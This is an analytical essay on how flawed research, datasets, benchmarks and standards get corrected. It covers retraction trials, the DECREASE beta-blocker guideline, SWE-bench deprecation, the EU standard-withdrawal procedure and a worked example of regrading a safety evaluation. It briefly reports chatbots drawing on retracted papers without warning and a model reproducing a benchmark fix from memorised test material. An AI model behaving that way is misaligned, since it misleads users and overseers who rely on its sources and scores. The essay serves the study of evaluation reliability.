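The larger one, *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, randomly divided about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In early 2024, a program called RetractoBot delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in one of the groups. The researchers then counted new citations for a year, starting three months after the last email so that articles already in press wouldn't affect the result.

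The two groups had practically the same citation rate. The estimated effect of the emails was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). If this is the coefficient from the trial's statistical model, which uses a logarithmic scale, it corresponds to a reduction in citations of less than 1%, and a reduction of more than about 5% is unlikely.

Of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question, 81% had not known before the email about any of the retractions in it. Only about one email in 16 got an answer, so the figure may not hold for all recipients, but lack of awareness is evidently common.

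A more likely explanation is that the emails reached only authors who had already cited the paper, whereas many new citations come from authors who have never cited it before. A warning in the database or reference software would reach those new authors just before they cite the paper. DeVito and colleagues note that reference software has begun to show such warnings, which could have reduced citations in both study groups and made the emails' effect harder to detect.

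The second trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether warnings lead to corrections. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues started with 27 retracted trials from one research group and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had used them as evidence. They judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88, in most cases substantially.

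Two publications had already been corrected, and the researchers sent emails about the other 86. They randomly varied how many authors received the email and whether the journal's editor did too. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62% but didn't lead to more corrections. Including the editor had no clear effect on replies or corrections. After a year, only nine publications had been corrected.

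The trial shows that a specific warning, sent to the people responsible, usually isn't enough to get a correction. It doesn't show how many authors would have made a correction without any email, because every publication got at least one. Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark any publication that cites retracted work until its authors have dealt with the problem. Readers would then see a warning even if the authors did nothing.

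### From retracted trials to medical guidelines

In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of retracted trials on systematic reviews. They found 847 reviews that had pooled the results of retracted trials with those of other trials, a calculation called a meta-analysis. They were able to reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses in these reviews, and repeated each one without the retracted trials.

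| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Both | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

These figures probably overstate how often bad trials had led to a wrong answer. Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data, which can make a result lose its statistical significance. Removing a random unretracted trial from each meta-analysis would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one. In about 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, leaving no data to analyze. The study counts these as changed too, and they may make up most of the "both" row. Learning that no evidence is left still matters to a doctor, but it's different from learning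 that a treatment does the opposite of what it was supposed to do.

Xu and colleagues took the 68 reviews whose conclusions had changed most and found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from them. These documents didn't necessarily give bad advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. In one review, 16 of the 19 trials comparing two anti-nausea drugs had been retracted, and the apparent difference between the drugs vanished without them. But the guideline that cited the review hadn't used that comparison.

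About 38% of the 847 reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have found the notice by checking a database before publication. The other 62% came out before any retraction, so only continued checking after publication could catch the problem. Evaluation reports that rely on a benchmark have the same weakness. Their authors can check for known faults before publishing, but other faults may be found later. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, came months after many developers had reported scores.

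### The DECREASE trials

The closest medical parallel to flawed official guidance on testing is a European recommendation on beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors hoped that giving them before surgery would prevent heart attacks, and a family of Dutch trials called DECREASE reported large benefits. Don Poldermans of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led this research and chaired the group that wrote the European Society of Cardiology's guideline.

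| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 1999 | The first DECREASE trial, with 112 high-risk patients, reports death or a heart attack in 3.4% of those on a beta-blocker and 34% of the others |
| May 2008 | POISE, an independent trial with 8,351 patients, finds fewer heart attacks but more strokes and more deaths |
| August 2009 | The European guideline recommends beta-blockers for several groups of surgical patients |
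| November 2011 | Erasmus dismisses Poldermans for scientific misconduct, including the use of unreliable data. He expresses regret but says that he did nothing wrong on purpose |
| July 2013 | Researchers at Imperial College London publish a re-analysis without the DECREASE trials |
| August 2013 | The European society and its US counterparts say that doctors shouldn't start beta-blockers routinely before surgery, and should decide case by case |
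| August 2014 | A new European guideline weakens the recommendation |

For the re-analysis, Sonia Bouri and her colleagues pooled the nine remaining trials, which included 10,529 patients. Patients who started a beta-blocker before surgery were 27% more likely to die within 30 days (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%). A review for the 2014 US guideline found a 30% increase when it left out DECREASE.

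The results depend heavily on POISE, which contributed about four-fifths of the patients in the re-analysis. POISE started patients on a high dose a few hours before surgery, whereas the European guideline advised doctors to start earlier with a low dose. Defenders of beta-blockers therefore argued that the harm came from the way POISE used them. This is plausible, but without DECREASE, there was little good evidence that starting earlier with a low dose saved lives.

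In January 2014 two of the Imperial researchers, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, estimated in the European society's own journal that the guideline might have caused up to 800,000 deaths in five years. The journal soon took the article down, saying it should have been peer reviewed first.

The estimate looks too high. POISE recorded about 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and the 2009 guideline estimated that Europe had roughly 7 million major operations a year on patients with cardiac risks. Even if all 35 million patients over five years had started a beta-blocker because of the guideline, there would have been about 270,000 extra deaths. Many doctors didn't follow the advice, and the lower dose may have been safer, so the real number could be far smaller. It is unknown, partly because nobody recorded which patients got the drug as a result of the guideline.

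The European society took about 21 months after the dismissal to tell doctors to stop routine use, and almost three years to replace the guideline. It could have issued a warning much sooner. NIST issued one within days after newspapers cast doubt on its random-number generator. Bouri and her colleagues argued that guideline bodies should withdraw the advice at once, even if blame is still in dispute.

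A search for retracted papers wouldn't have caught the two main DECREASE trials of beta-blockers, because the journals that published them seem never to have retracted them. Automated checks for retractions can only find work that a journal has already acted on, so the warning had to come from the university's investigation and from people who followed the news.

### Datasets that stay in use

A well-documented case in AI research concerns privacy rather than errors. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, video of people walking across its campus. Most of the people in each dataset had not consented to the collection, and researchers had used both datasets to develop facial recognition and surveillance software.

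*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third one, and found that researchers kept using the two withdrawn datasets. Copies of the data and models trained on the images were still available after the originals were deleted. So were new datasets that other groups had made from them, such as a version of DukeMTMC for recognising the same person on different cameras.

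Taking a dataset down without leaving a clear notice can make correction harder, since someone who finds a copy has no official page that explains what was wrong. NISO's rules avoid this problem for articles by keeping the title, authors and retraction label online even when a publisher has to remove the article completely, for example because of a court order. A benchmark's maintainers could do the same with little effort by keeping its page online with a notice and a list of known derivatives. People who have the data under another name would still need to find out where it came from.

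### AI systems that use retracted papers

Retracted work can also re-enter science through AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and write papers. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that these systems could spread errors faster than people correct them. If several systems draw on the same unreliable paper and then cite each other's output, the result may look like independent confirmation.

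Chauhan cites two tests of how chatbots handle retracted papers. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Yao and colleagues looked at 93 retracted articles about stem cells and found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of them when answering questions.

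These striking results come from models that are now well out of date. A model can't take account of a retraction issued after its training unless it looks the paper up, so the outcome depends a lot on whether the system searches for notices. Current systems may well do better if their developers connect them to a retraction database. The experiment on corrected EU laws described earlier supports this, since the larger models nearly always picked the right version once it had a label.

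To give developers a reason to do this, Chauhan proposes a score for benchmarks of AI research systems:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{all citations that support a claim})}$$

A report that supports its claims with 50 citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.96. Citing a retracted paper to discuss its retraction doesn't count against the system.

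The score is easy to calculate from public data, but it has some weaknesses:

- Retracted papers are rare, so a system that ignores retractions altogether may still score about 0.998 on ordinary topics. Chauhan therefore considers the score informative mainly for disputed topics and those prone to fraud.
- A report with no citations gets a perfect score.
- Every citation counts equally. If the main conclusion rests on one retracted trial, adding 49 sound references on side issues raises the score from 0 to 0.98 without making the conclusion any safer.

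A stricter test would be to remove the retracted papers and check whether the system reaches the same conclusion, as Xu and colleagues did with meta-analyses. This would take more work, because someone would have to run the system twice and compare the answers.

### Blame and honest errors

COPE describes retraction as a way to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors", but many researchers experience it as a punishment. In *No shame, no blame* (2024), Tim Kersjes, who leads the team that handles such cases at the publisher Springer Nature, recalls authors who offered a correction as long as the original article, or threatened to sue. In his slides for *Requiem for the Retraction* (2024), he also describes an author who asked the journal to wait until after graduation.

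Retractions seem to hurt authors' reputations. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an analysis in which a retraction reduced citations to the authors' other work by 10%, or by 20% if it involved misconduct. Readers apparently distinguish somewhat between misconduct and honest mistakes, but authors who admit an honest mistake may still be cited less.

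It's less clear how many corrections this prevents. Authors initiated only 9% of the retractions that Xu and colleagues studied, but that is weak evidence that fear keeps honest authors quiet. 71% of those retractions involved problems with the data, and 13% of the trials came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. People who fabricate results wouldn't report themselves even if retraction carried no stigma.

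Several researchers have proposed separating honest errors from misconduct. Daniele Fanelli suggested a version of this in 2016, and later proposals had three or even five types of retraction. Another would replace retractions with minor, major and complete "amendments". Matsubara (2025) makes the most modest proposal in *A Personal Note on “Retraction Notes”*, which is that the title of the notice should indicate when the author asked for the retraction.

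Kersjes thinks separate types would lead to fewer retractions. Editors rarely know whether an error was deliberate, so they would have to wait for a university to investigate. Labelling a case as misconduct would also invite lawsuits. If honest errors had their own category, every ordinary retraction would look like an accusation, and authors would dispute the label. These objections are strong against any system that requires editors to judge intent, but weaker against Matsubara's idea, because the editor knows who asked for the retraction. Still, an author who expects to be caught could request a retraction first to get the better label.

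There is also a case for keeping some of the stigma. Richardson (2024), who presents both sides, notes that formal penalties are rare. The US Office of Research Integrity sanctions only about ten people a year, so embarrassment may be one of the few things that deter fraud.

Medical journals can already avoid much of this when an unintentional mistake, such as a wrong calculation, changes the results but the underlying research is sound. The journal can retract the article and publish a corrected version with an explanation, according to *La retractación de artículos científicos*. The authors keep a valid publication, and readers can see what changed.

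Benchmark maintainers do something similar when they release a repaired version, and most errors in evaluation guidance are probably of this kind. Nobody alleged misconduct over METR's penalty term or CORE-Bench's prediction intervals. Maintainers lose little by issuing a new version number, which makes it easier for them to admit a fault.

But the mild wording can also hide how serious the fault was, as it did when OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench Verified "supersedes" the original. San Joaquin and colleagues want deprecation notices in catalogs to work much like retraction notices, and the journals' experience suggests recording a result's status separately from the cause of the fault. A maintainer can fill in a field that only shows whether people can still rely on the result as soon as the fault is confirmed, without judging anyone's conduct, and add the explanation later.

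## Who can withdraw an evaluation, and what happens to decisions based on it?

The people who created a flawed benchmark can correct it or advise against using it, but they can't make anyone stop using the old version. Most public benchmarks have open licences, which let people keep and share their copies. Developers are also free to ignore a large AI company, ranking site or safety institute that advises against a benchmark. Stronger powers exist only where a law gives a test or standard some legal effect. For example, the European Commission can end the legal benefit of following a flawed standard, which took 29 months for one standard on wood chippers. Reopening decisions based on a flawed test is even harder, because few rules require it.

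### Who could make the decision

A benchmark's authors know it best and can either repair or retire it. But San Joaquin and colleagues point out that they may resist deprecation to protect their earlier work, software and reputation. Some have stopped maintaining the benchmark. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a university group runs out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to deprecate the test, gets no reply within a set period, and deprecates the test itself.

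A large AI developer has the money and data for a thorough audit. OpenAI could pay five engineers to review each flagged task in SWE-bench Pro, and it had records of how models had failed. Its opinion also carries weight, since developers like to report scores that customers can compare with those of rival developers. But a developer whose model leads on a flawed benchmark has little reason to criticise it.

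A ranking site can act quickly. Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index about three weeks before OpenAI retracted its recommendation. The site has less at stake because it doesn't build the models it ranks, though such a site may sell services to the companies that do. It also doesn't have to explain its choices or hear appeals, even when changing a benchmark puts one company's model ahead of another's, as this change did.

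Only a regulator can attach legal consequences to using a bad test. In urgent cases, it can also act first and consult later. In another of San Joaquin and colleagues' scenarios, the institute deprecates the chemistry test before telling its authors. They appeal and add new compounds and data sources, and the institute then directs people to the improved version. But a regulator's mistake affects everyone at once, and companies will lobby the regulator.

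For most benchmarks, a public warning from an author, user or ranking site is probably enough, because little besides reputation depends on the score. If a law or a decision to release a model depends on the score, somebody needs the authority to say that it no longer counts.

### OpenAI's conflict of interest

OpenAI has played several of these roles. It built SWE-bench Verified from an academic benchmark, reported its own models' scores on it, advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and then retracted that advice.

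The timing was convenient for OpenAI both times. When it dropped Verified in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record. OpenAI had announced a record on Pro for its own GPT-5.3-Codex earlier that month. By July the best score on Pro was 80.3%, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation the day before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6%.

None of this shows bad faith, and there are good reasons to believe the findings. OpenAI described its methods, and some of its evidence reflected badly on its own models. In one transcript that OpenAI published in February, GPT-5.2 reproduces the official fix to a problem after seeing only part of a sentence from the description. Outsiders had also reported faults in Pro months before OpenAI did. Scale AI, which owns Pro and would presumably have preferred to find fewer faults, later reached a similar estimate for the same kinds of fault.

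The engineers who audited Pro saw only tasks that an automated filter had already flagged, so the audit doesn't show how often they would call a sound task broken. This weakness matters more because of the conflict of interest. OpenAI reports that "not broken" wasn't the most common label for any flagged task, whereas Scale AI's engineers rejected more than a fifth of the complaints from their own AI-assisted audits. OpenAI's filter may have been more accurate, or its reviewers may have expected to find faults.

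I'd expect a conflict of interest to affect which benchmarks a company audits, and when, more than what the audit finds.

OpenAI could have checked Pro's tests before recommending the benchmark, but it checked them only after other companies' models had overtaken its own. Publishing the full list of broken tasks would have let others check the result. In February, OpenAI also cited GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, as a model for future benchmarks because experts write its tasks privately. Private tasks are harder to leak, but OpenAI would control a test on which its own models compete, and outsiders could check less of it.

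### How the EU withdraws a standard's legal effect

The strongest existing mechanism applies to standards. According to the European Commission, a recognised European standards body develops a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, and companies can use the standard to show that a product complies with EU law. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can still prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually simpler.

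Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, a member state or the European Parliament can challenge a standard by sending the Commission a detailed explanation of why the standard doesn't fully satisfy the law. The Commission consults a committee or sector experts before deciding. If it hasn't yet published its reference to the standard, it can publish it, with or without a restriction, or refuse to. If it has already published the reference, it can keep, restrict or withdraw it. A researcher or company that finds an error can't file an objection, and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

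France used an older version of this procedure, in the EU's machinery law, to challenge the safety standard for wood chippers. Workers feed branches into these machines by hand through a chute, and rollers pull the wood towards the blades. Several workers had died or been seriously injured after the rollers caught a hand, a foot or a piece of clothing. Some had climbed into the chute to clear it. None of the victims could stop the machine, because they couldn't reach the safety device or because it failed, according to the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Directive on the safety of in-service wood chippers* (2016).

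| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2012 | France objects, after finding it difficult to get the standard itself changed |
| December 2014 | The Commission decides to withdraw the reference |
| March 2015 | The withdrawal appears in the new list of harmonised standards |
| August 2016 | France sets deadlines for making existing machines safe |
| April 2020 | The European standards body CEN publishes a replacement |

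France argued that two sections of the standard didn't properly account for operators who get caught and can't reach the emergency stop. In its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2014), the European Commission agreed, noting that machines designed to the standard posed major risks and that fatal accidents had already happened.

After the decision, the French ministry told its inspectors, "The standard still exists, and only its legal significance has changed." Manufacturers could still use it, but they now had to show separately that their machines protected people from the moving parts. They had no approved replacement for more than five years, although the ministry had expected one within about two.

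BSI, the British standards body, explains in *Forestry machinery* (2020) that its committee voted against the replacement text, partly because it felt that the standard "does not seek to improve safety". BSI had to publish it anyway because it is a member of CEN.

### The same procedure under the AI Act

The AI Act uses the same system. If a high-risk AI system follows a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, which could include accuracy and robustness. Europe's adoption of the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create this presumption by itself, because the Commission would also have to publish the standard's reference there.

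The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. One reason was that the standards weren't ready. At that point, the Official Journal listed no harmonised standards for the AI Act.

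If a future robustness standard required the kind of prediction interval CORE-Bench used, which shrinks to a single point when all runs agree, a member state could object. The Commission could then restrict the reference to the standard so that the faulty clause no longer gave a presumption of compliance. The rest of the standard would keep its legal effect, much as in a partial deprecation.

The procedure suits this kind of error, but it is too slow. If it took 29 months again and METR's time horizons kept doubling every 207 days, they would grow about 19-fold before it finished. It also can't be applied to a benchmark that no harmonised standard relies on.

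General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, currently fall under a different arrangement. Their developers can sign a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a standard would. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly as standards emerge. The code has no equivalent of a formal objection that would suspend one faulty passage, so a correction depends on the AI Office starting a review.

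### An official list of deprecated benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the AI Office keep lists of deprecated benchmarks, beginning with tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. The office would regularly review the benchmarks that developers use, drawing on published scores and criticism, its own tests and expert advice. It would publish a deprecation report with each entry, and the benchmark's developers could appeal. The office would also notify national authorities and affected AI developers. Any developer with a model on the EU market would have to update its model card (the public summary of a model's abilities and limits) and technical reports by a deadline.

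The legal basis for the last step looks weak. The proposal relies on Article 15 of the AI Act, which tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and Article 51, which lets it supplement the benchmarks used to classify models with systemic risk. Neither clearly allows the Commission to order changes to a model card. Article 53 is a better starting point, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. But they only have to give that documentation to the authorities on request, so the public might never see the change.

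The AI Office would bear much of the cost. Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours judging flagged tasks in one benchmark. Reviewing 20 benchmarks a year in that much detail would take about 8,000 hours, the work of roughly five full-time staff, and tests of dangerous chemistry or biology need experts who are harder to find. Developers could add a note to a model card with almost no effort. Running a replacement test is cheap for a large company but could be a burden for a small one with several older models. Benchmark authors, often academics with no maintenance budget, would have to write the appeals.

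SWE-bench shows how easily such a list could give bad advice. San Joaquin and colleagues' sample report would have directed users to SWE-bench Verified from November 2025, three months before OpenAI advised against using it. If the AI Office had then followed OpenAI in recommending SWE-bench Pro instead, it would have had to correct the list again in July. The office should therefore be willing to deprecate a benchmark without naming a replacement.

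Wrongly listing a sound product or test can also do lasting damage, as in a dispute over an Italian lawn mower. In 2013, Latvia's consumer authority obtained a mower whose blade came within 87 mm of the rear wall of its casing. The 2010 version of the standard required at least 120 mm, but the manufacturer had followed the 2006 version, which set no minimum. In May 2014, a notice about the mower appeared in the EU's weekly list of risky products. The manufacturer withdrew the mower from the market to get the notice removed. The Commission nevertheless backed Latvia in June 2015, and Sweden then announced a ban on selling or using the mower.

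In *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), the EU General Court found that the 2006 standard had still given a presumption of compliance until the end of August 2013, when the company says it stopped making the mower. The ruling, which came 32 months after the notice, established only that the authorities couldn't treat the mower as non-compliant just because it failed the newer standard, not that the mower was safe.

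An appeal that took 32 months would be useless for most AI benchmarks. The AI Office could reduce the risk of a wrong listing by first marking a benchmark as "under review", like a journal's expression of concern, and giving its authors a few weeks to reply. It would also have to watch for self-interested complaints, since a developer whose model scores worryingly high on a test of dangerous abilities would benefit if the test were deprecated.

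San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that authorities could block access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. That goes too far if the benchmark was acceptable when the developer used it, and it could push developers to report fewer results. A public list of deprecated benchmarks with reasons, and a duty to add a note to old scores, would bring most of the benefit with much less risk.

### Corrections and political revisions

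Guidance sometimes changes for reasons other than errors. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, describes 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. NIST published several drafts for comment and held workshops before releasing it in January 2023.

In its AI Action Plan, released July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In a notice above the framework, NIST says a revised version is in progress and cites the instruction. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its upcoming work to advance the administration's priorities. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published revision.

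The White House presents the change as a defence of free speech. The plan calls for AI that reflects the truth and not "social engineering agendas". Critics reply that biased decisions and false information are well-documented harms, and that a risk management framework shouldn't omit them for political reasons.

The instruction lists subjects to remove but doesn't identify a false statement or a failed method, so it is a policy change rather than a correction. A correction should point to a specific claim and give evidence that people with different politics could check. Some of the framework's existing content, such as its advice to prioritise diversity in the teams that manage AI risks, was also a policy choice, and an elected government can reasonably choose differently. But a government's dislike of the subject doesn't weaken the technical case for measuring whether a hiring system treats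 groups differently.

Readers could mistake a policy change for a correction. A company that finds the passages on bias gone from the new version might conclude that researchers had discredited the methods. NIST could prevent this by keeping version 1.0 online, listing what it removed and labelling those removals as policy changes. It could also publish a draft for comment, as it did with the original.

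The revision could also have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it follows the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the framework. If NIST revises the profile too, the requirements for this defense will change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

### When a test behind a decision proves faulty

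After the Commission withdrew its approval of the wood-chipper standard, several thousand chippers were still in use in France. The French Ministry of Agriculture told employers to examine each one against the rules that had applied when it went on sale. Employers had 12 months to fix the most dangerous types, such as those with a chute low or short enough for a worker's hand or foot to reach the rollers, and 18 months to fix the rest. Until then, they had to take interim precautions or stop using the machine, and schools had to keep students away from any chipper with a known safety problem.

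This is a sensible way to treat decisions based on a bad test, but it was slow. The instructions came 20 months after the Commission's decision, so some unsafe machines could have stayed in use for more than three years after that decision. Much of the burden also fell on employers, who hadn't caused the problem. They were responsible for the machines they owned, while the ministry only "invited" manufacturers to assess theirs and offer solutions.

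The lawn-mower ruling protects people who relied on a standard in good faith, but authorities can still act against a product presumed to comply if they show that it fails to meet the law. Similarly, an AI regulator would need evidence about the model itself, beyond the existence of a newer test.

AI developers have said little about reopening decisions based on faulty evaluations. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its safety and deployment decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, but in its two announcements about SWE-bench, it doesn't say whether it rechecked any past decision. The errors may have had little effect, since a release probably never depended on one public coding test. But tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than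 it is, which is more dangerous for a safety decision than making it look more capable. It's unclear whether any large developer's safety framework specifically lists a faulty test as a reason to reopen a release decision.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this. Signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe the justification no longer holds, for example because of developments that undermine the validity of the model's evaluations. A serious grading error seems to qualify. However, the developer is the first to judge whether the error is serious enough, and an updated report doesn't necessarily change the decision.

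US state laws are less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It doesn't expressly require them to reopen a release decision when a test proves faulty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that repeats a score after learning it's wrong might lose that exception.

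A lot can depend on how an evaluation is corrected, as this invented case shows. A company's policy requires extra safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 42, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards. Six months later, an audit finds that the scoring program rejects some valid solutions on 20 of the tasks. The model had passed 4 of those 20 and 38 of the other 80. The company regrades the stored transcripts and finds that 12 of the 16 answers marked as failures on those 20 tasks were valid solutions.

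| Method | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original grading | 42 of 100 | 42% |
| Dropping the faulty tasks | 38 of 80 | 47.5% |
| Regrading the faulty tasks | 54 of 100 | 54% |

If the company drops the faulty tasks, the model stays below the limit and the release decision stands, but if it regrades them, the model should have had the extra safeguards. Regrading is better here because it uses all the evidence, whereas dropping the faulty tasks removes ones the model is good at (it solved 16 of the 20). The company should choose the method before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one avoids reopening its decision and call that a correction. It should also regrade a sample of the successes, in case the scoring program marked some failed attempts as successes.

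The original result was weak even without the grading error. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the score of 42% was less than two standard errors below the 50% limit. A policy that required extra safeguards whenever the margin of error reached the limit would have applied to this model even with the faulty grading.

If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can add the safeguards for every user within days and remove them if a fuller test shows they weren't needed. It should also tell customers and regulators who relied on the 42%. If it has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, it can warn people and publish a safer version, but it can't change or recall copies already downloaded.
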